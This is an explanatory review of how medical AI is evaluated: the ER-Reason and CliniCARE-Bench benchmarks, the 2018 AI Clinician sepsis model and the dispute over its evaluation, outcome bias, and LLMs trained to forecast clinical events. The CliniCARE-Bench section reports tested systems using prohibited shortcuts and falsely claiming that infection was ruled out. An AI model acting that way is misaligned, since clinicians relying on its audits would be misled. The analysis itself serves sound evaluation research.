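A model that misses the diagnosis in six cases out of ten is not simply reading it off the record. Some of those misses may reflect coding habits, though, since an emergency doctor may record "chest pain" where a model names the most likely disease. The results in the other two columns are less impressive when compared with the last row. Calling every patient "urgent" would match the staff 55% of the time, and the best model beats that by only about 8 points.

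In the step-by-step test, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right final diagnosis in 70.1% of cases, and in 88.1% when the prompt also included the physicians' explanations of each finding. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. However, in one of the explanations they quote, the physician calls pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis, which gives the model part of the ranking. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may work partly by directing the model's attention.

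They also attribute a fall in accuracy at later steps to early errors that carry forward. But GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse (61.9%) when it was shown all the evidence at once, which should have helped if those errors were the main problem. This comparison isn't decisive either, because the two prompts differ in other ways.

### CliniCARE-Bench: auditing a finished record

*CliniCARE-Bench* tests models on questions about past care, so it doesn't need to hide what happened later. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, worked with clinicians on 25 audit scenarios and applied each to 30 MIMIC-IV patients, for a total of 750 cases. In one scenario, the model must determine whether a patient with dangerously high potassium received calcium, which protects the heart, before the drugs that lower potassium. In another, it must determine whether doctors reversed a blood thinner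 as guidelines recommend.

The system under test gets a question and a set of tools instead of a prepared summary. It can request the patient's laboratory results, notes, drug doses and scan reports, run calculations, and search a shared folder of clinical policies. These policies include the KDIGO guideline on kidney injury and the sepsis measure of Medicare, the US public insurer. The system has to work out which policy applies and cite both the policy and the patient's data. A log records every request.

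One scenario asks whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system first sets a baseline, preferably the lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission. Under KDIGO, a rise counts if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL or reaches 1.5 times the baseline. For a baseline of 0.9, the lower of the two limits is 1.2, and the four possible verdicts work out like this:

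| Creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.0, then 1.3 | Yes |
| 1.0, then 1.1 | No |
| 1.0, with no second test | Indeterminate: lack of data |
| Any values, if the patient is on long-term dialysis | Indeterminate: medically ambiguous |

One normal creatinine value isn't enough for a "no", because the peak may have come later. In a dialysis patient, creatinine no longer reflects how well the patient's own kidneys work, so more tests would not help. A "yes" means only that the injury followed the scan. Under the scenario's instructions, the system must not claim that the scan caused it.

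The discharge summary remains available throughout and may well mention kidney injury, so clinicians wrote a rubric for each scenario that lists required steps and prohibited shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone or treating the time a scan was ordered as the time it was done. GPT-5.5 checks the report and the log against the rubric. CliniCARE-Bench thus leaves in the kind of giveaways that ER-Reason tries to remove from the record, and takes off points for relying on them.

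### How the reference verdicts came about

Clinicians set the rules, and two clinicians vetted every scenario and labelled each rule as coming from a guideline, established knowledge or a choice made for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each case using the full rules, which the tested systems don't get. All three models agreed on 556 cases, two agreed on 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11.

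Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict. They agreed with that verdict in 64 of the 70 (91%, kappa 0.87), including all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If clinicians disagreed at the same rate on all 183 split cases, they would dispute about 46 verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. That is substantial, given that neighbouring systems in the ranking are never more than 2 points apart.

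Chatrath and colleagues had the clinicians in this check read the three models' reports rather than the patient's record, so that they could spend their time on medical judgment. But if all three models overlooked the same blood test, the clinician had little chance of noticing, so the clinicians' perfect agreement with the models on unanimous cases is weaker evidence than it appears. In a separate check, two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases and agreed with each other on 80% of them.

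### What the systems got right, and how

The best of the 16 systems tested reached 76.1%. Eight of them appear below, with figures in percent. "Without shortcuts" counts a verdict only if it is correct and the system used no prohibited shortcut.

| System (August 2026) | Correct | Correct without shortcuts | Definite verdict where the reference is indeterminate | Indeterminate verdict where the reference is definite |
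|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 31.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9 | 59.1 | 38.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 5 by four cases, and GPT-5.5's votes counted toward the reference verdicts. The differences in the second column are much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro is within 4 points of the leader on plain accuracy but more than 13 points behind when answers that use shortcuts are disqualified.

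Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little, because the error rate in the third column is always higher than in the fourth, but Claude Opus 5 abstains more often than the reference does. The published rates imply that 150 reference verdicts are indeterminate and 600 are definite. Claude Opus 5 gave a definite verdict in 48 of the 150 cases and abstained in 63 of the 600, for a total of 165 indeterminate verdicts. Its problem is choosing the wrong cases to abstain on, and a general instruction to be more cautious would not fix that.

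One case shows that a system can reach the correct verdict without an adequate investigation. A patient with liver disease was confused and had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had tested the fluid for infection, so the record is not enough to determine whether infection caused the confusion. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, and seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. Only GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the missing test, but it still answered "no". The three systems that gave the correct verdict met none of the rubric's required steps.

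The policy folder had less effect than expected from the design. Removing it from five systems on a subset of 148 cases changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models may have learned the main guidelines in training, and some questions, including the one about kidney injury, already include much of the rule.

### Recorded decisions and written policy as anchors

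ER-Reason's final tasks use what clinicians recorded as the answer key. This catches a model that would send home a patient the doctors admitted. It cannot catch the doctors' own mistakes, and it penalizes a model that avoids them. If a team forgot to give calcium to a patient with a potassium of 6.8, an answer key based on the team's actions would favour a model that also left it out. Grading against written policy exposes the omission, because the rule does not depend on what the team did.

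Policy is a poor standard for judging care when the rule doesn't suit the patient or the period. The benchmark draws on a 2022 heart failure guideline and a 2023 transfusion guideline, while the MIMIC-IV admissions run from 2008 to 2022. An audit can therefore fault a doctor for not following advice that hadn't been published yet. One of the criteria the judges disagreed on most concerned a heart failure treatment whose use depends on the year. A doctor may also have had a good reason to depart from the policy but not recorded it. The "medically ambiguous" verdict covers some of these cases. For instance, when the record doesn't show whether a doctor stopped a drug on purpose, the system should pass the question to a person.

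Neither benchmark uses the patient's health outcome to judge the care. Suppose doctors follow the chest pain guideline, send a patient home, and the patient has a heart attack two days later. ER-Reason's answer key would still be "discharge", and the care would still pass a policy audit. That may be fair to the doctors, who could not have known, but it means neither benchmark could reveal that a guideline leads doctors to send too many such patients home.

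CliniCARE-Bench also has no questions about what to do next. In the kidney scenario, the system looks up creatinine values from the two days after the scan, which the doctor didn't have when deciding whether to order the scan.

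## Judging treatment by its result: the sepsis model of 2018 and outcome bias

Another way to grade medical decisions is to check whether the patients lived. The best-known attempt predates medical chatbots. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a program that recommended treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs and can kill. The program, called the AI Clinician, took in numbers from the chart and put out doses; it was not a language model. Its only reward was survival for 90 days, and it drew most of the objections that apply to any grade based on patient outcomes.

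### States, doses and a reward for survival

Sepsis can lower blood pressure until organs fail. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. The wrong dose of either can harm the patient, and doctors differ widely in how much they give.

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They used 80% of the admissions for training and divided up to 72 hours of each admission into four-hour steps. Each step has 48 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory values and age. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a patient state. Two more states stood for death and discharge.

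At every step the program recommends one level of each treatment, which makes 25 possible combinations:

| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Fluids (mL per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

Komorowski and colleagues then counted how often each combination, given in each state, led to each of the other states. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A patient who survived earned +100 at the end of the sequence, a patient who died earned −100, and no step before the end earned anything. These counts and rewards give every combination a value in every state:

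value of a dose = sum over next states of probability × (reward + 0.99 × value of the next state)

If 80% of patients survive after a final dose, its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If 85% survive, the value is 70. The algorithm starts with random recommendations, computes all the values, switches each state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats until the recommendations stop changing. The factor of 0.99 makes a late death count almost as much as an early one.

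### Evaluating a policy that nobody has followed

Trying the finished policy (the full set of recommendations) on patients would have been unsafe, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from records of patients whom doctors had treated their own way. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. In simplified form:

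weight = product over all steps of (chance that the policy gives the recorded dose ÷ chance that doctors give it)

estimated value = sum of (weight × reward) ÷ sum of weights

Komorowski and colleagues let the policy give its preferred dose 99% of the time, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the 24 other doses. Suppose a patient has three steps, and doctors give the preferred dose half the time. If the patient received it at every step, the weight is (0.99 ÷ 0.5)³, or 7.8. If one of the three doses was instead one that doctors give a quarter of the time, the weight falls to 0.007, and whether the patient lived or died hardly affects the estimate.

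The team built 500 versions of the model and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on the remaining MIMIC-III patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because the data from those hospitals lacked 90-day survival. The policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

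Some later information leaked into the evaluation, because the database records a blood test at the time the sample was taken, hours before doctors see the result. When Komorowski and colleagues shifted the timestamps of the slow tests four hours later, the estimated value barely changed. The result was less stable when they varied the grouping used to model the doctors' behaviour, with the policy's lower confidence bound exceeding the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

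The article called the value of the AI Clinician's treatments "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and said the work needed clinical trials. Publicity made stronger claims. Digital Health reported a claim that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, a figure that does not appear in the article's main text. In Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, senior author Aldo Faisal said that a doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career while the system had learned from nearly 100,000. Most of those patients were in the test data, and the policy learned from 13,666 admissions, close to the number of patients Faisal said one doctor sees.

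### Confounding by indication

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Suppose they treat 80 of 100 patients with severe sepsis and 20 of 100 with mild sepsis:

| Group | Deaths among the treated | Deaths among the untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

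The treatment lowers mortality in both groups, yet the treated patients die almost twice as often overall. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

Under the AI Clinician's reward, treated patients in this example average +34 and untreated patients +64. A program that cannot distinguish severe from mild cases would therefore learn to withhold a treatment that works. A program that can distinguish them would treat everybody, because severe patients average +20 with treatment and 0 without it, and mild patients average +90 with treatment and +80 without it. Treating all 200 patients would lead to 45 deaths, compared with 60 if none were treated.

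Importance sampling also depends on which variables the state includes. To evaluate a policy of never treating, it uses only the untreated patients. If the state includes severity, each untreated severe patient has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The weighted death rate is 30%, which is correct. If the state leaves out severity, every untreated patient has the same weight and the estimate is 18%. Never treating would then look better than the doctors' actual decisions, under which 25.5% of patients died.

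The AI Clinician's 48 variables included measures of severity, so it had more information about how sick patients were than the program in the example. But a doctor may start a vasopressor because the patient looks grey and confused, and the variables may not capture that. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every such factor, so clinicians have to judge whether something important is missing.

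Grouping patients into states can also discard information that the record contains. Gottesman and colleagues trained sepsis policies on similar MIMIC-III data with 100 states, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Treatment recommendations based on a patient's condition should not vary this much with how the algorithm happened to group patients.

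### How few patients the estimate rests on

Gottesman and colleagues also counted how many patients contribute to such an evaluation. Their policy had 750 states, like the AI Clinician's, but always gave its preferred dose. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the recommended dose at every step, and these patients had short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients from start to finish. If doctors agree with a policy on 70% of decisions, and each decision is independent, they will agree on 13 in a row about 1% of the time.

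The 99% rule in the AI Clinician's evaluation technically keeps every patient in the calculation, but it probably adds little information, because a single disagreement can cut a patient's weight by a factor of a thousand.

The estimated benefit is also hard to believe. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion between value and mortality, which with the AI Clinician's discount becomes

value ≈ 0.99ⁿ × (100 − 200 × mortality)

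where n is the number of steps. With 14 steps, about the average in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in the test hospitals. The policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. If the patients who dominate the estimate had very short stays, the figure could be as high as 8%, still half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. A better choice of doses for two existing treatments is unlikely to have done so much, and an estimate that leans on unusually healthy patients is a simpler explanation.

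### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The sharpest criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that, in the original article's results, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors usually had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. They concluded that the evaluation favoured healthy patients and penalised the program little for bad advice in difficult cases, where advice that differed from the doctors' decisions could go ungraded.

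Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, answered a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate rests on the healthiest patients, since the method discards anyone who received a drug. They denied that this explained their own result, pointing out that the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This shows that the program had not simply learned to do nothing. But the same method evaluated both policies, so the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's recommendations may still have been less sick than the others.

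The plot of mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, the AI Clinician's other main evidence, has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues drew such plots for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three showed the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. When the policy is no treatment, the gap equals the dose given, and sicker patients get bigger doses. Most of the other policies' recommendations are tiny compared with the largest doses on the plot, so the gap still mostly measures how much the doctors gave. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues corrected a different flaw. Their original plot had counted a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less as a perfect match. Their new plot adds up the gaps without letting them cancel, but it doesn't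 adjust for severity.

Rarely used doses can also look better than they are. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), a later study of sepsis data, summarises Jeter and colleagues' concern that common treatments for severely ill patients have reliably poor results, while uncommon ones can have high but noisy estimates. If a dose has a true survival rate of 80%, there is a 33% chance that five patients who receive it will all survive, giving it a perfect record. An algorithm that picks the dose with the best record out of 25 will often pick one that did well by chance. Gottesman and colleagues saw their own policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, probably for this reason.

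Komorowski and colleagues replied that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. That is a low threshold, since 25 equally common doses would each be chosen 4% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose 5% of the time or less. Gottesman and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of using the program to find the best of the treatments that doctors often give.

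Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the program and published the case of a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. But their version used one-hour steps and was trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one patient's case in a different model is weak evidence about theirs.

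The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted part of it to come from restoring blood pressure, which responds to a vasopressor almost at once. When survival is the only reward, the program has to judge a dozen or more decisions from a single number at the end. Komorowski and colleagues answered that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that improving a measurement can worsen survival. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) likewise warned that a program rewarded only for blood pressure might give too much vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-authored both Gottesman papers, so the AI Clinician's own developers made much of the case for caution.

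They also agreed with Jeter and colleagues on the practical question. In their reply, they described the program as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and said it may have learned some wrong decisions.

### Sepsis models after 2018

Some still hoped for large benefits after the dispute. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment advice from models like the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. It also describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient as "largely unknowable", a good reason to doubt any estimate that precise.

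A newer model advises when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, researchers trained it on records from more than 3,500 patients and tested it on nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose care matched its advice died less often in hospital. It often recommended starting earlier than doctors did, but patients who started even earlier than it advised did worse. Because the model advises on a single decision rather than a sequence of 13 doses, more patients match its advice, which avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems. Severity can still distort the comparison, because patients who get the drug very early may be the ones whose doctors were most worried.

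Researchers can grade individual decisions without survival data. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, used a grid of possible treatments for each case. Experts rated every cell, and the highest-rated cell counted as the optimal decision. A physician's score therefore depended on the experts' ratings rather than on whether the original patient lived, much as a HealthBench score depends on the physicians who wrote the criteria.

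### Outcome bias

Expert reviewers can also be biased if they know how the case ended. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor recommends heart surgery to a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when the man survived than when he died, even though they had all the information the doctor had. Yet those who were asked said the result should not affect their ratings.

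Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, found the same bias in specialists. They collected 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed during anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, with the same care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. They then asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care. In 15 of the 21 cases, the reviewers judged it more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

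Outcomes can be relevant to a fair judgment. A hospital chart leaves out some of what the doctor saw, so a bad result can be evidence that the doctor overlooked something. Suppose a reviewer thinks a decision is equally likely to have been good or bad, and that patients die after 8% of good decisions and 16% of bad ones. If the patient dies, the chance that the decision was bad rises to 67%. If the patient survives, it falls only to 48%. This reasoning doesn't excuse the students, who already knew everything the doctor knew.

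Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model that acts as a judge. They could give it the same answer about the vancomycin dose with two versions of the later record, one where the patient's creatinine returns to normal and one where the patient needs dialysis. If the judge is told to grade the decision on what the doctor knew on day 3, the answer should get the same score with either record, and a consistent difference would be outcome bias.

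If the judge applied a fixed list of criteria without seeing the later record, that would prevent outcome bias at the grading stage. The bias could still enter earlier, if the model that writes the criteria has read how the case ended. CLR-voyance leaves out patients who died or were readmitted, but a less serious complication could still lead that model to give a reasonable choice a negative weight. A direct test would be to swap the endings before the model writes the criteria, then compare the new list with the original.

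## Training models to predict what the chart records next

Forecasts are easier to grade than the doses the AI Clinician chose, because researchers had to estimate how patients who never received those doses would have fared on them. If a model gives a patient with pneumonia a 70% chance of needing a ventilator before discharge, the rest of the chart usually shows whether the patient needed one. A formula can then compute a reward from the forecast and the outcome, without a rubric.

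### Questions from the earlier notes, answers from the later ones

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) built a training set this way from the free-text notes in MIMIC-III. They took 702 admissions with at least nine timestamped notes and picked a random decision point before discharge in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the notes up to that point and wrote about ten yes-or-no questions about the rest of the stay. The same model separately answered the questions from the later notes, and the team discarded those the model could not settle. That left 6,900 questions, of which 500 were used for testing. The answer to about a quarter of the questions is "yes".

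Gemini wrote the questions without access to the later notes, which guards against hindsight leakage. A writer who knew that the patient would bleed on day 6 might add a question about bleeding to day 3, when nothing yet pointed to it.

Some questions are about care actions, such as whether the patient will receive dialysis or a blood transfusion, and others are about health outcomes, such as whether the patient will die in hospital. A question about whether a sputum culture will grow a harmful organism is partly about each, because the answer depends on what is in the patient's lungs and on whether someone sends a sample.

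The method takes its answers only from the notes and doesn't use MIMIC-III's tables of drugs and laboratory results. If a patient received a transfusion that no later note mentions, Gemini may have wrongly answered "no". Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the automated answers may contain errors and leave a more rigorous audit to future work.

The policy model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It read the notes up to the decision point, wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability.

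### Why the true belief scores best

Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers would not teach a model to give useful probabilities, because a "yes" that the model thinks 51% likely would earn as much as one it thinks 99% likely. The Brier score penalises the distance between the forecast and the event instead:

Brier penalty = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average penalty is

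q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the true chance. If that chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 1.0 has 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the average would be 0.32 for a forecast of 0.8 and only 0.20 for a forecast of 1.0, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

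Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Turtel and colleagues report Brier scores but trained the model on another strictly proper score, the log score. It is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so higher values are better. With a true chance of 0.8, the two compare like this:

| Forecast | Average Brier penalty | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
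| 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.93 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The Brier score and the log score are both best at a forecast of 0.80, but the log score penalizes false certainty much more. A forecast of 0.99 scores better than one of 0.50 under the Brier score but worse under the log score.

In practice, the choice of scoring rule may not matter much for accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on about 7,000 questions about news events, using a different scoring rule each time. On the test questions, the average Brier penalty fell from 0.1861 before training to 0.1648 after training with the Brier score and 0.1653 after training with the log score.

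One patient's outcome is not enough to judge whether a forecast of 70% was right. If the policy model makes four forecasts of whether a patient will need a breathing tube connected to a ventilator (intubation), each forecast's advantage is its log score minus the average log score of the four. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method for news events.

| Forecast | Advantage if the patient needs intubation | Advantage if not | Average if 70% of such patients need it |
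|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.61 | +0.78 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.45 | +0.06 |
| 0.7 | +0.23 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | −1.16 | −0.01 |

For any single patient, the update favours the forecast closest to what happened, which here is 0.9 if the event occurred and 0.3 if it didn't. The forecast of 0.7 does best only on average across many similar patients. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would raise the averages to +0.37 for 0.7 and +0.35 for 0.9, leaving almost no penalty for overconfidence. The comparison of scoring rules left out this division because it distorts the incentives that a proper score provides.

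### Accuracy and calibration after training

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting forecasts into bins, usually ten, and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened in each bin. A forecaster that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. AUROC measures how well a forecaster ranks events by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

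The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Forecaster | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Events among the 50 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24.8% | 0.1996 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.1994 | 0.127 | 0.699 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1457 | 0.042 | 0.795 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.1453 | 0.040 | 0.799 | 42 |

The untrained model could tell likely events from unlikely ones, although Lightning Rod Labs, the researchers' employer, says on its blog that the model "adds no predictive value." Of the model's 50 highest forecasts, 32 (64%) came true, compared with 27% of all the test questions. The company bases its claim on the model's Brier score, which matched the constant forecast's because the model's probabilities were off.

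A simple correction, fitted on the training questions, might have repaired much of that. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing training on a proper score with an external calibrator that has the same data and computing budget, but Turtel and colleagues did not include such a calibrator. Stretching or shrinking all the forecasts by one rule cannot change their order, so the rise in AUROC shows that the model learned something more. It may have partly learned which events are common. The figures pool all kinds of questions, so a model can raise its AUROC by learning that transfusions are more frequent than deaths, even if it gets no better at distinguishing between patients.

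The lead over GPT-5, one more event among the top 50 forecasts, is too small to be meaningful. The 500 test questions come from only about 50 admissions, so one unusual patient can affect ten answers. GPT-5 also had no training on the task. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that either model's original training data may have included MIMIC-III. *Future-as-Label* avoided this problem by using only events that happened after the model's training data ended, which is impossible with an old public database.

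### TRIAGE: reasons for both outcomes

Researchers can read the probability that a model assigns to the word "yes" just before it answers, instead of asking it to state a number. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found that reasoning can ruin this measure. They asked gpt-oss-120b whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. When it answered immediately, the probability of its chosen answer averaged 86%. When it reasoned first, that probability exceeded 99.98% for every patient. They call this collapse into near-certainty risk polarization. Such answers give a doctor little help in deciding which patient to see first.

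They found that 72% of the written rationales ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which all but determined the answer that followed. The rationales also tended to cite evidence for only one side. For one patient, the model predicted death in one rationale, citing low albumin and falling platelets, and survival in another, citing improving oxygen levels and healthy kidneys. The model's uncertainty therefore showed up in which rationale it happened to write. Averaging many answers would recover some of that uncertainty but take much more computation.

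TRIAGE trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write the evidence for each outcome separately, then answer without first writing a verdict. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that stands for death. To create training examples, a stronger model assumed each outcome in turn and listed only the measurements that supported it. The smaller model learned to imitate these lists, followed by the patient's actual outcome.

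Reinforcement learning then compared the predicted log-odds of death, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), across patients. A response about a patient who died was penalised unless its log-odds were at least 1 above the average for each survivor in the batch. A gap of 0.7, for example, gave a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A response about a survivor was penalised unless its log-odds were at least 1 below the average for each patient who died. A further term applied the log score to the final answer.

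The first version of the paper, from June 2026, covered three benchmarks and reported a 3.3% improvement in AUPRC and an 81% reduction in calibration error over competing methods. AUPRC, given in percent, measures how well a model ranks patients who had the event at the top, and a random ranking scores about the same as the event's frequency. A revised version covers five benchmarks and includes GRU-D, a specialised neural network that gives no explanations.

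| Benchmark | Event | Frequency | AUPRC, gpt-oss-120b | AUPRC, GRU-D | AUPRC, TRIAGE | ECE, gpt-oss-120b | ECE, TRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | Death in hospital | 14.2% | 43.4 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 0.263 | 0.044 |
| P19 | Sepsis within six hours | 4.0% | 6.7 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 0.321 | 0.039 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 13.2% | 31.0 | 49.0 | 54.1 | 0.244 | 0.032 |
| MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 13.4% | 27.9 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 0.172 | 0.035 |
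| eICU | Death in hospital | 17.6% | 47.4 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 0.196 | 0.038 |

TRIAGE clearly beats GRU-D only on MIMIC-III. On P12, MIMIC-IV and eICU its lead is about as large as the variation between runs. Still, it matches a specialised model while also giving reasons. Giving reasons for both outcomes seems to help. On P12, before reinforcement learning, a version that did this reached an AUPRC of 56.4, compared with 53.4 for a version that answered without reasoning and 43.1 for one that gave reasons for a single outcome.

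The improvement in calibration came mostly from reinforcement learning, which cut the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.038. Part of that improvement may be the reversal of a distortion introduced in the imitation stage. Half of the examples in each imitation batch had the event, which teaches a model to overstate the risk of something that happens to 4% or 14% of patients. The reinforcement learning batches kept the natural proportions.

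### Predicting care and recommending it

An accurate forecast of what a team will do can still be bad advice. The doctors in Alghamdi's vancomycin study lowered the dose for only 13% of patients, so a calibrated forecaster at that hospital would put the chance of a lower dose at 13% on average and earn a high reward. If the dosing calculator was right to recommend a lower dose far more often, anyone who treated those forecasts as advice would leave many patients on too much vancomycin.

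*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) distinguishes choosing a treatment, which means finding the option with the best expected result by the patient's own values, from imitating clinicians, which means matching what they usually do regardless of the result. If doctors in some community prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a model that imitated them would learn that rule whether or not it prevented heart attacks. Rewarding a model for forecasting care actions has the same weakness.

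Clinicians don't feel bound by their colleagues' habits either. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of treatment decisions made with information from AI, some participants thought other clinicians didn't know when to watch and wait, so they rejected the action most of their peers preferred.

Forecasts of health outcomes avoid this problem but have another, because treatment changes the outcome. Suppose an infection kills 5% of patients who get antibiotics early and 40% of those who don't, and doctors treat 95% of patients early. A calibrated model would forecast a risk of death of about 7%, which is the average under usual care. A doctor who withheld antibiotics because that risk seemed low would raise it to 40%. Deciding on treatment requires estimates of the risk with and without the drug, and estimates from charts are again subject to confounding by indication.

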